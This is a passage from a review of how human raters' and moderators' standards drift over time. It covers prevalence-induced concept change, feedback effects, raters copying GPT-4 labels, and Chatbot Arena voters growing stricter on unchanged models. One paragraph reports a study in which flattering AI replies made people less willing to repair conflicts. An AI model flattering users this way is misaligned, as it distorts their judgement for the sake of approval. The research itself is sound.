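The choice of kappa formula greatly affects measured agreement when hate speech is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, one of which is hateful. One labeller finds it and the other marks all 100 as harmless. They agree on 99% of the posts, but Cohen's kappa is 0. Randolph's kappa, with two categories, is 0.98. A platform that switched formulas between years could report a large change in agreement even if the labels stayed the same.

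Collective drift probably doesn't explain the Setswana figures, although they resemble what it would produce. If all three students were growing stricter together, labels made at the same moment would reflect the same standard, while labels made weeks apart would not. Agreement should then be lower after ten hours than after ten minutes. It was 0.80 in both ranges, although the shorter one contains only 120 tweets. The drop from 0.98 to 0.80 comes after the first minute, and people's standards don't change that fast.

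Joint work would explain this drop better. The students were supposed to work independently and could not see one another's labels, but all three labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times. They typically spent between 9 and 20 seconds on a tweet, so they had to be within a few tweets of each other each time. They were probably working at the same time, and may have been sitting together and talking. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend shared sessions because agreement was so high under these conditions. Such sessions might well raise agreement, but psychologists noticed in the 1970s that observers who work together can also drift together.

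Differences between batches are another possible explanation. Kappa was 0.92 in the first main batch and 0.60 in the last. The average time between the first and last label was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, so comparing short and long intervals largely means comparing early and late batches. If most of the 901 tweets came from early batches, differences between batches could account for about 0.27 of the 0.33 gap in kappa.

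Harder tweets are not an obvious cause, since agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly it was in Setswana. Irony could still have been more common in later batches. The students were also busier during those batches, which overlapped with deadlines and exam preparation. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate these explanations. The study doesn't include that comparison, but its timestamps are public.

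The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the work went on. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but a change in standards could have the same effect. Someone who uses three labels equally often in random order has an average run of 1.5. If they start giving one label to 60% of tweets and split the rest evenly, their average run rises to 1.8, even if they think carefully about every tweet.

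Since none of the students labelled the main batches twice, the study can't show whether any of them changed their mind about a tweet.

### Repeated falsehoods and repeated wrongdoing

Moderators see some false claims repeatedly, and repetition makes a claim seem truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested whether it affects people who judge content for a living.

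The 199 moderators who completed the first experiment worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines. They first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The difference was about the same for true and false headlines.

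In a second experiment with 239 other moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. For them, repetition no longer made the false headlines seem truer. The same change worked in samples of the general public in both countries. It seems to do more than a general warning would, since *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant benefit from telling people that some statements might be false. However, these moderators may also have remembered their first accuracy ratings and stuck to them.

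Each experiment took place in a single session, so neither measured the effects of years of exposure. But they suggest a problem with showing the same raters the same stored transcripts every year. If an invented fact in a transcript becomes familiar, raters may mark it down less, and the panel would seem to have become more lenient about honesty in general.

Repetition can also make wrongdoing seem less wrong. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, texted headlines about corporate misconduct to 607 American adults over 15 days. On the sixteenth day, the participants rated how unethical the behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 100. Headlines they had seen before averaged 79.40 and new ones 80.85. Each doubling of the times they had seen a headline lowered its rating by about 0.55 points. Participants were also less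 angry about the repeated headlines, and this reduced anger statistically accounted for much of the effect.

The effect is small, and the participants were not moderators. Participants also saw identical headlines, whereas a moderator mostly sees new posts of a familiar kind. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to different descriptions of the same wrongdoing, but did not test this. However, the study compared repeated and new headlines on the same day, so it could not have detected whether two weeks of bad news had made participants more lenient about all wrongdoing, which would have lowered both averages.

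*Content Moderator Startle Response* studies 78 moderators in the Philippines and Estonia, all in their first six months, to examine what helps people get used to shocking material. *Longitudinal Comparison of Psychological Outcomes of Professional Content Moderators*, by Savio, Balammal and colleagues, studies the psychological health of 311 moderators in a resilience training programme. A moderator who no longer flinches at a violent video may still remove it because the policy bans it. Emotional desensitisation is more likely to affect decisions that the policy leaves to the moderator's judgement.

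No long-term measurements of moderators' severity appear to be public. To measure it, a platform would have to give moderators the same posts months or years apart, for example as hidden repeats among their normal work, and publish how many decisions changed in each direction. Without such data, it is hard to tell even whether moderators become stricter or more lenient. Desensitisation would make them more lenient, but they could become stricter as they gain experience with coded insults, or if they broaden their idea of a violation when clear violations become rare.

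### When the rules change

On 7 January 2025, Meta loosened its hate-speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". Among other changes, the new version allows users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, which the old one prohibited. A moderator who removed such a post in 2024 but left an identical one up in 2025 may simply have followed the policy in force each time, with no change in their own judgement.

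The old label still correctly records whether the post broke the rules in 2024, but not whether it breaks the current rules or whether the moderator thought it was hateful. If a developer tested a new AI moderator against labels from 2024, the system would lose points for following the current policy.

A platform could separate the effects of a policy change from changes in its raters by having current moderators judge stored posts under both versions of the policy. In a hypothetical example, they judge 1,000 posts that moderators judged in 2024.

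| Moderators | Policy | Violations among 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2024 | 300 |
| Current | 2024 | 330 |
| Current | Current | 220 |

The panel has become stricter, since current moderators find 30 more violations than their predecessors under the same rules. But the new policy is looser and reduces the count by 110, so the platform's records would show a fall from 300 to 220, as if moderators had become much more lenient.

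This works only if current moderators can still apply the old policy. After a year under the new rules, they may let through some posts the old rules banned, so the 330 could be too low and the panel stricter than it seems. The platform could check this with posts that both versions clearly treat the same, such as threats of violence. If moderators' decisions on those posts have changed, the new wording is not the direct cause.

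Even a change to the labelling task that looks purely practical can matter. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment in which people labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task. One version put every option on a single screen, and another reversed the order of hate speech and offensive language. These differences affected the performance of models trained on the labels. If a platform redesigned its labelling screen between two rounds and the labels changed, it could mistake the effect of the redesign for drift, even if its policy had stayed the same.

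A new policy may also change the raters themselves. Moderators who spend a year leaving certain insults up might come to find them normal and become more lenient about similar posts that neither the old policy nor the new one mentions. This would be real drift, and it could remain after the platform restored the old rules.

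## Experiments on what shifts a rater's standard

A moderator who has become stricter over a year has also gained experience, seen different posts and perhaps read the news. Records of past decisions can't show which of these influences made the moderator stricter. Researchers can test one influence by changing only that influence for a random half of the participants. They have done this with how common violations are and with contact with AI, both of which matter for panels judging AI models.

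### When blue dots become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for the other this share began to fall after 200 dots and reached 6% by dot 351. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

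The first group judged the in-between colours the same way at the end as at the start, but the second group called more of them blue at the end. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. When examples of a concept become rare, people widen it to include cases they used to leave out.

The effect still appeared when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and also when the share of blue dots dropped to 6% all at once. When blue dots became more common instead, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

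In another version, the experimenters asked some students to give the same answer if they saw a dot again, and offered some of these students $10 for being among the five most consistent participants. Both groups still shifted. The researchers estimated that, compared with a group given neither the instruction nor the prize offer, the shift was about 30% smaller in the group offered the prize and about 27% larger in the group given only the instruction. A company is therefore unlikely to gain much by merely asking its raters to be consistent.

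### From dots to research ethics

Levari and colleagues found the same effect with 800 computer-generated faces. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see more of the neutral ones as threats.

Their last study comes closest to a values evaluation. In it, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on people. The researchers had used ratings from several hundred other people to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give participants a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction.

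For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third throughout. For the others, it fell after 96 proposals and was 4% for the last 72. These students rejected ambiguous proposals more often at the end than at the start, while the first group's standard stayed the same.

This is direct evidence that rarity can change moral judgments of written material. But the students judged all the proposals in one session, and the proposals averaged only 25 words. The researchers tested warnings, instructions and payment only on judgments of dot color. A rater who has to give a reason for each verdict may find it easier to stay consistent than someone judging whether a dot is blue.

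Not every shift of this kind is a mistake. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a radiologist shouldn't start seeing tumours in healthy tissue because tumours are rare. A company that wants to compare two releases needs its raters to keep the same standard for both, as the radiologist should for every scan.

### How a model can halve its violations and hardly seem to improve

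Suppose a panel checks 1,000 replies from each of two releases, and 200 in each set are borderline. The panel flags every clear violation but only some of the borderline replies.

| | Old release | New release, same standard | New release, wider standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Borderline replies flagged | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Total flagged | 150 (15%) | 75 (7.5%) | 135 (13.5%) |

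The new release commits half as many violations by the original standard, but if the panel now counts more kinds of responses as violations, the company sees the rate fall only from 15% to 13.5%.

The measured rate is

c + b × p

where c is the share of clear violations, b is the share of borderline replies, and p is the probability that a rater flags a borderline reply. In the example, c falls by 7.5 percentage points. But p rises from 25% to 55%, and since a fifth of the replies are borderline, this adds back 6 points. If only one reply in twenty were borderline, the same change in the raters would add back 1.5 points, and most of the improvement would still show. A company can therefore protect itself to some extent by reporting clear violations separately.

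### Why rarity might widen a concept

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss an explanation from range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Parducci developed in the 1960s. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen, and partly by its rank among the other items. In symbols:

judgment = w × R + (1 − w) × F

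R is the item's position in the range, from 0 to 1. F is the share of other items the item exceeds, and w is the weight a person gives to the range.

If replies range in badness from 0 to 10, a reply with a badness of 5 has an R of 0.5. At first it is worse than half the others, so with R and rank weighted equally, the judgment is 0.5. Later, as replies improve, it is worse than 90% of the others, and the judgment rises to 0.7. A rater who objects to anything above 0.6 will now flag the reply, although neither the reply nor the cutoff has changed.

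The theory also predicts when the effect should disappear. If the new release occasionally produced a reply with a badness of 25, R would drop to 0.2 and the judgment to 0.55, so the rater would let the original reply pass. Albrecht and Spektor cite 2022 experiments by Levari in which extending the range this way reduced or removed the effect. A panel that sees a few extreme failures might therefore become more lenient about ordinary ones, even if violations overall are rarer.

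Context may also affect how similar stimuli seem, as well as how people categorise them. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the colour shift. In a separate task, people rated only how similar the stimuli were, and these ratings also depended on which stimuli were common.

### With feedback, people shift the other way

Psychologists knew of an opposite effect long before the dot experiments. When people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, or medical scans for tumours, they miss more targets if targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. In the paper's own analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target,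 but didn't reliably change how well they could tell targets from other items.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found one reason for the contradiction. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged coloured dots with and without feedback on each answer, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the earlier study, but fewer when they got it.

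Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "not blue" and compensate by saying "blue" more. People with feedback can notice their mistakes instead. Suppose someone misjudges one dot in ten, whatever its colour. If 500 of 1,000 dots are blue, they miss 50 blue dots and wrongly call 50 others blue. If only 100 are blue, they miss 10 and wrongly call 90 others blue, so nine in ten of the corrections they receive are evidence that they say "blue" too readily.

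Caruso and colleagues likewise found that feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift towards reluctance. The exact size is uncertain because small studies tended to report larger effects, which may reflect publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

Taking feedback away doesn't always make people widen a concept. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analysed an online contest in which 803 people, many of them medical students, sorted pictures of skin lesions into cancers and harmless moles. Without feedback, they were very slightly more willing to report cancer when it was rare, but the difference could easily have been chance. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) studied experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells. According to Caruso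 and colleagues, without feedback, rarity didn't significantly shift either group's standard.

Medical images may leave less room for a concept to widen because a lesion either is or isn't a cancer, whereas people without feedback can define "blue" or "unethical" as they like. If that explains the difference, judgments of tact or candour should shift more like judgments of the dots than judgments of the lesions.

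### A challenge from a neural network

Albrecht and Spektor question whether prevalence-induced concept change is a general feature of the mind. They trained a small neural network with a short-term memory to sort numbers into two categories, then tested it on a sequence in which one category was rare. It classified nearly all the common items correctly but only 61% of the rare ones. Its errors therefore favoured the common category, whereas Levari's students erred towards the rare one.

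They conclude that learning from a sequence of examples is not enough to produce the human effect. But the simulation is weak evidence about people. Although the network got no feedback during the test, Albrecht and Spektor had trained it on correct labels to minimize errors. Its training therefore resembled the experience of Lyu's participants who received feedback, and they also favoured the common category.

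In experiments by Devine and colleagues, making thin bodies rarer or more common changed how young women judged body size but not how young men did. The men's judgments did shift when the frequency of muscular bodies changed. A change in frequency may therefore shift judgments most for qualities that people already care about. If so, a panel of raters could widen its idea of one kind of violation, such as racism, while its standard for another, such as overconfidence, stayed the same.

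### Which experiments resemble a values panel?

Raters on a values panel seldom get true feedback because there is no answer key, and they often judge short replies one at a time, as the students judged proposals. The experiments without feedback are therefore the better guide for borderline replies. They suggest that a panel will either keep its standard or become stricter as models improve.

Reading a long transcript to find a single concealed lie resembles searching luggage. If lies are rare, the rater may miss a larger share of them. The same panel could then become stricter about borderline replies and worse at finding hidden violations, and these changes could partly cancel out in the total number of violations flagged.

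Feedback from supervisors can also shift a rater's standard. A company can correct its raters against answers its own staff have agreed on. If most of the test cases are harmless, most corrections may be for flagging too much, and raters could become more lenient. Training on a set that is half violations could make them stricter. In Wolfe's contest, people were more willing to report cancer immediately after a round with feedback in which half the lesions were cancers.

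### Learning a bias from AI

Contact with AI can also change people's judgments. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the first, people saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether they were on average more sad or more happy. The right answer was "sad" half the time, but the first 50 participants chose it 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and chose "sad" for 65% of new sets of faces.

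A second group of 50 people then worked alongside the network. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Over the 300 rounds with it, their first answers averaged 56.3% "sad", and reached 61.4% in the last 50 rounds. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they can't have copied it.

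Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or were mistaken about where the answers came from. The table shows each group's average rise in "sad" answers from its starting level, in percentage points.

| | Participants believed it was AI | Participants believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers came from AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Answers came from people | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The last figure could easily be chance. The network had more influence partly because its answers were more biased than people's, and partly because participants trusted AI more. Participants who knew they were working with the network changed their answer 33% of the time when their partner disagreed, compared with only 11% for those who knew they were working with people.

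A second experiment, with 120 people, shows that AI can improve judgment too. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots moved right. One algorithm overestimated this by 25 points on average, and people's own overestimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points while they worked with it. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had about the same influence. Asking raters whether AI has affected their standards may therefore miss much of the effect.

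In both experiments, the AI gave a verdict on every item that participants judged. Ordinary chatbot users mostly see answers without verdicts on whether those answers are honest. The third experiment is closer to their situation. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85% of these pictures. Participants chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28% to 27%.

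*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that flattering AI replies can make people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it. Participants also trusted the AI more. They were thinking about their own conflicts, so the result doesn't show whether they would also judge a stored transcript differently. To test this, an experimenter could randomly assign people to different amounts of contact with a flattering chatbot, then have them all score the same stored transcripts.

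### When raters copy the AI's suggestions

Raters who see an AI's answer before they give their own may adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 quotations from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4 and others saw none.

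The workers' majority verdicts overlapped with GPT-4's labels by 40% on average without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19, and an analyst would have drawn a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels against the workers' verdicts using F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a model adds wrong labels or leaves out right ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

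The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident, took no less time, and did as well as the others on comprehension questions about the task. Suggestions also increase agreement among raters, since everyone sees the same ones. If a panel started using AI between two evaluations, its inter-rater agreement might well improve even though its verdicts were no longer independent.

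GPT-4's labels matched those of Llama, a model from Meta, more closely (0.62) than either model's labels matched those of the unaided workers (0.47 and 0.44). So if raters on any panel secretly copied one model, they would probably also raise the other's score.

### Does the change last?

Schroeder and colleagues don't report how the same workers labelled quotations once the suggestions were no longer shown, so their results show copying but not a lasting change of standard. Glickman and Sharot found a change that carried over to new items, but they say how long it lasts still needs testing.

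Wolfe's contest provides some evidence about rarity. People could take part in several rounds of 80 pictures over six days, which let Wolfe compare 2,080 pairs of consecutive rounds. After a round with feedback and few cancers, people were more reluctant to report cancer in the next round. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next round as in the first half, and showed no sign of fading when hours or days separated the two rounds. Rounds without feedback had no measurable effect on the next round.

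In Lyu's second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had learned a narrower definition from feedback kept it after the feedback stopped, even though targets became rare again. People seem to remember a standard they have been taught, while a shift that comes only from the mix of items may be a contrast effect that disappears when the mix changes.

A momentary effect can still produce a trend over many years. If raters see mostly good replies in every session, the contrast can make them stricter each time, even if nothing carries over between sessions. This could contribute to the harsher votes on unchanged models in Chatbot Arena. To separate the explanations, a company could have its raters rescore stored replies after a break, without access to AI and with the same mix of good and bad replies as in the original round. This would stop the copying and keep the contrast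 with surrounding replies the same, so any remaining shift would be better evidence that the raters' standards had changed.

Adding stored replies to a new evaluation also changes the mix of replies that raters see. In the example with the two releases, clear violations make up 10% of the old replies and 2.5% of the new ones. If raters see equal numbers of both, the share is 6.25%, and they may be more lenient than they would be with the new replies alone. Comparing the old and new replies within that session is still fair, because raters judge both in the same context. But the company shouldn't use the shift it measures there to correct scores from a session with only new replies.

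## Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged models, 2023 to 2024

Experiments that control what people see usually last minutes or days. Chatbot Arena has a much longer record of votes, and some of its models stayed the same for months. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes on unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that people's verdicts had changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rejected both answers, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

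### Four buttons and two kinds of judgment

A visitor to the site types any prompt and gets answers from two models, shown only as A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that a model's reputation doesn't influence it.

The site's founders built it to rank models by such comparisons, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena*. But a vote of "both are bad" is an absolute judgment that neither answer was good enough. A rival platform offers two relative options, "left preferred" and "right preferred", and two absolute ones, "both good" and "both bad", according to Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

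LMSYS, the research organisation that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, published a log of the votes in August 2024. It records the two models, the vote, the time and some facts about the prompt, such as its language and length, but no text. Chen and colleagues began their analysis with 1 May 2023, two days after the site added the "both are bad" button.

The log contains 129 models. Of these, 33 are dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 have fixed open weights, such as llama-2-70b-chat. The analysis excludes the other 23 names, such as gemini-pro, because they could point to a changing model. The remaining votes cover 2,231 frozen pairs, meaning pairs in which both models stay the same.

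### A higher bar with the same winner

In the threshold model that Chen and colleagues use, a voter rejects both answers if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

where q_A and q_B are the qualities of the answers as the voter sees them, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts. Otherwise the voter picks the better answer. The invented example below shows six battles between the same two models, with the votes of someone who accepts a 4 and of someone who insists on a 6.

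| Battle | Quality of A | Quality of B | Vote if r = 4 | Vote if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | A | A |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | A | A |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | B | B |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | A | Both bad |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | A | Both bad |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | B | Both bad |

The stricter voter rejects half the pairs and the other voter rejects none, but A wins two thirds of the decisive votes (those for one of the answers) in both columns. A gets two out of three from the stricter voter and four out of six from the other.

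This depends on which battles drop out. If B had given the better answer in battles 4, 5 and 6, A's share would have risen from a third to two thirds, even though both voters would still agree on the better answer in every battle.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a stable share. Chen and colleagues rate models with the Bradley–Terry model, which infers each model's strength from its wins and losses against all opponents. One way to derive it is to assume that the quality of a model's answers varies at random according to a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. If the models have strengths a and b, then

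P(vote for A) = [a / (a + b)] × [1 − exp(−(a + b)e⁻ʳ)]

The threshold r appears only in the second bracket, which is the same for B, so raising r removes the same fraction of both models' wins. A's share of the decisive votes therefore stays at a / (a + b). Quality may follow a different distribution from the one assumed here, though, so whether the share is stable can be checked only against the votes.

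### Comparing each pair only with itself

The overall rate at which voters rejected both answers doesn't show the change in their standards, because the models improved so much. The average rating of the models in each month's battles rose by 245 points, enough for a typical model from August 2024 to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often, in 19.4% of battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

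To separate the voters from the models, Chen and colleagues fitted the regression

rejection = α_pair + β × months + noise

Each pair has its own baseline, α, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. Suppose voters reject a weak pair 20% of the time in January and 22% in February, and a strong pair 12% of the time in February and 14% in March. If the site shows only the weak pair in January, both equally often in February and only the strong pair in March, the overall rate falls from 20% to 17% to 14%. The regression still gives β = 2, because each pair's rate rose by 2 points in a month.

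For the real votes, β is 1.71, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.1. The interval is wide for more than a million votes because Chen and colleagues allowed for events that affect everyone's votes in the same week, and more votes don't average out a shared change. Without that allowance, the standard error would have been less than half as large.

Estimated separately for each month, the rejection rate for the same pair was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. The overall rate rose by only 1.2 points, so the arrival of better models must have lowered it by roughly 16 or 17 points. The monthly estimates imply that the rate for the same pair rose by an average of about 1.2 points a month over the whole period. The headline figure of 1.71 is higher because voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, when the rate rose faster.

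Half the votes are on pairs that people judged over about two months or less, so the 15-month trend comes from joining many short, overlapping records. The increase is smaller for pairs with longer records, at 1.54 points a month for those judged over at least three months and 1.10 for those judged over at least six. The six-month group is small and consists mostly of open models from 2023. Raters' standards may have risen more slowly for these particular models, or the short records may exaggerate the trend.

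Fourteen pairs can be compared directly, without a regression, because each had at least fifty votes between May and October 2023 and at least fifty between February and August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rate rose by about 1.5 points a month. The pairs included small open models and models that were strong for their time, such as gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0.

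If each pair's rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of all fourteen rising would have been one in 16,384. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but either stricter voters or harder prompts could have raised all fourteen rates.

### Which answer people preferred

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer (decisive votes), whose share fell by 1.62 percentage points a month. The share of ties hardly changed. Among pairs of models whose ratings differed by at least 20 points, the stronger model won 66.7% of decisive votes. The estimated trend in this share during 2024 was 0.00 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval that allows for a total change of up to 1.9 percentage points in either direction. The rejection rate rose by about 14 percentage points over the same months.

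The results for 2023 are less stable. The stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level during the first months, then partly recovered. From December 2023 on, it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The early fall may mean little, since there were few votes and few models in those months, but it would also be expected if voters had become worse at telling answers apart or if the new prompts suited the weaker models better. The evidence for stable comparisons therefore covers only about nine months of the period.

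An average share can also hide opposite changes in individual pairs. Even small changes could affect a leaderboard, since *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a small number of votes can change which model comes first.

Changes in what people ask can also affect comparisons. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When the simulated site shifted from the first task to the second and retired one model halfway, the final ranking differed from the one with all four models still active. The retired model's old results no longer reflected how it would perform on the new prompts. This matters on Arena, where Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public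 models had stopped appearing regularly, most without an announcement.

Absolute drift can also affect a ranking, depending on how analysts count rejections. Chen and colleagues' main ratings count "both are bad" votes as draws. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and more rejections reduce the share of decisive votes from 64% to 50%. Its average score falls from 0.607 to 0.583 and its rating lead shrinks from about 75 points to 58, although it still wins two thirds of decisive votes. Chen and colleagues checked that this didn't affect their results by rating the models again without any draws.

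Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of a later set of Arena votes, scores a rejection the same as a loss. If raters' standards rose, this coding would make models appear to lose more often.

### The same voters and the newcomers

Chen and colleagues compared voters' later votes with their own earlier ones to separate individual change from turnover. They could follow 24,508 voter identifiers for at least a month. These were 6% of all identifiers but accounted for 29% of the votes on frozen pairs. Within identifiers, the rejection rate rose by 1.90 points a month.

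This calculation assigns each voter a single level of strictness and each pair a single level of quality. It could be wrong if, for example, some voters particularly disliked certain pairs and saw them mostly in later months. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared votes cast at least a month apart under the same identifier on the same pair. The rise was 2.30 points a month, but only 11,642 votes met this condition, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.6. This confirms that there was a rise, but doesn't show that the true figure is higher than 1.90.

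Later newcomers were also harsher. Chen and colleagues used only the first recorded vote from each identifier and found a rise of 1.25 points for each month of arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than one in May 2023. They had no earlier recorded votes, so they can't have learned to be stricter by voting on the site. They may have used better AI elsewhere, or the site may have attracted a different kind of person by then. First votes can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how the 2024 newcomers would have voted in 2023.

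The voter identifiers are a weakness in this analysis. LMSYS derives them from network addresses, so a family or an office may share one, and the same person may have several. If a new person starts voting from an old address, both people count as one voter. Because later newcomers are stricter, such replacements would tend to make that voter appear to grow harsher even if no individual changed.

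Replacement probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The rise within identifiers was 1.90 points, compared with 1.25 among newcomers. If a new person were behind every address each month, the two rises should be about the same. Experience on the site may explain part of the gap, since controlling for the number of earlier votes reduces the 1.90 to 1.50. The comparison between 1.90 and 1.25 is only suggestive because the two figures come from different sets of votes.

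Experience is linked to strictness in a second way. In the same month and on the same pair, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers. They may have raised their threshold or become better at spotting mistakes, but the votes don't show which, because either change would lead them to press the same button.

Stored answers with known flaws could help to show whether people are reading more carefully or have changed their threshold for rejecting an answer. An experimenter could use some dull but correct answers and some impressive answers with a hidden factual error. If rejections rose only for the answers with errors, people would have become more careful readers. If rejections rose just as much for the dull answers, the threshold must have changed.

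### Adaptation-level theory and the missing contrast effect

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory. The psychologist Harry Helson developed it between the 1930s and the 1970s, starting from a problem in colour vision, according to Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*. The basic idea is that people judge things against a reference level formed by past experience. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* writes it as

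J = k × (S − A)

where J is the judgment, S is the thing being judged, A is the reference level and k is a constant that fits the result to the response scale. If k is 1, an answer of quality 6 gets a judgment of +1 from someone used to 5s and −1 from someone used to 7s.

In Helson's theory, A is a weighted average of all the similar things a person has experienced, with recent ones counting for more. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* specifies a geometric mean, which is an ordinary average taken on a logarithmic scale.

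*bayes4psy*, a paper about statistical software, includes a demonstration in which participants judged the weight of small canisters they couldn't see. One group spent ten rounds on light canisters (45 to 85 grams), and the other spent ten rounds on heavy ones (145 to 185 grams). Both groups then switched to the same medium set without being told. At first, the group used to light canisters rated the medium ones about two steps heavier on a nine-step scale than the other group did. The groups' judgments converged over the next ten rounds.

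Campbell, one of the psychologists who had warned about changes in observers, applied the theory to happiness with Brickman in 1971. They described a "hedonic treadmill", in which people's expectations rise with their circumstances, leaving them no more satisfied than before. The overall rejection rate on Arena followed this pattern, ending near where it began even though the models were far better by then.

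Chen and colleagues found no evidence that voters are harsher on a pair of answers after seeing an excellent answer in the previous battle. They could test this because the site chooses the models, so voters don't control how good their previous pair is. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of a rejection in the next battle fell by 0.11 percentage points, a change that could easily be zero. A comparison within identifiers showed a slightly larger fall of 0.25 percentage points.

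A single battle may be too small a part of a voter's experience to have a detectable effect. Over the months, rejections rose by 7.32 points for every 100-point rise in the average rating of the site's models. If adaptation caused all of that rise, the previous battle made up at most about 1% of a voter's reference level, because the first test would probably have detected a larger share. Such a small share is plausible for people who have read hundreds of AI answers elsewhere. Adaptation to the canisters was much faster, since fifty lifts were enough to replace the old reference level.

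The absence of an immediate effect is therefore compatible with slow adaptation, but it isn't evidence for it. The monthly figures can't confirm slow adaptation either, because the models' average rating rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of .99), and anything else that grew steadily over the same months would also fit the votes. For example, people may have heard more about AI mistakes or started to use AI for more important work.

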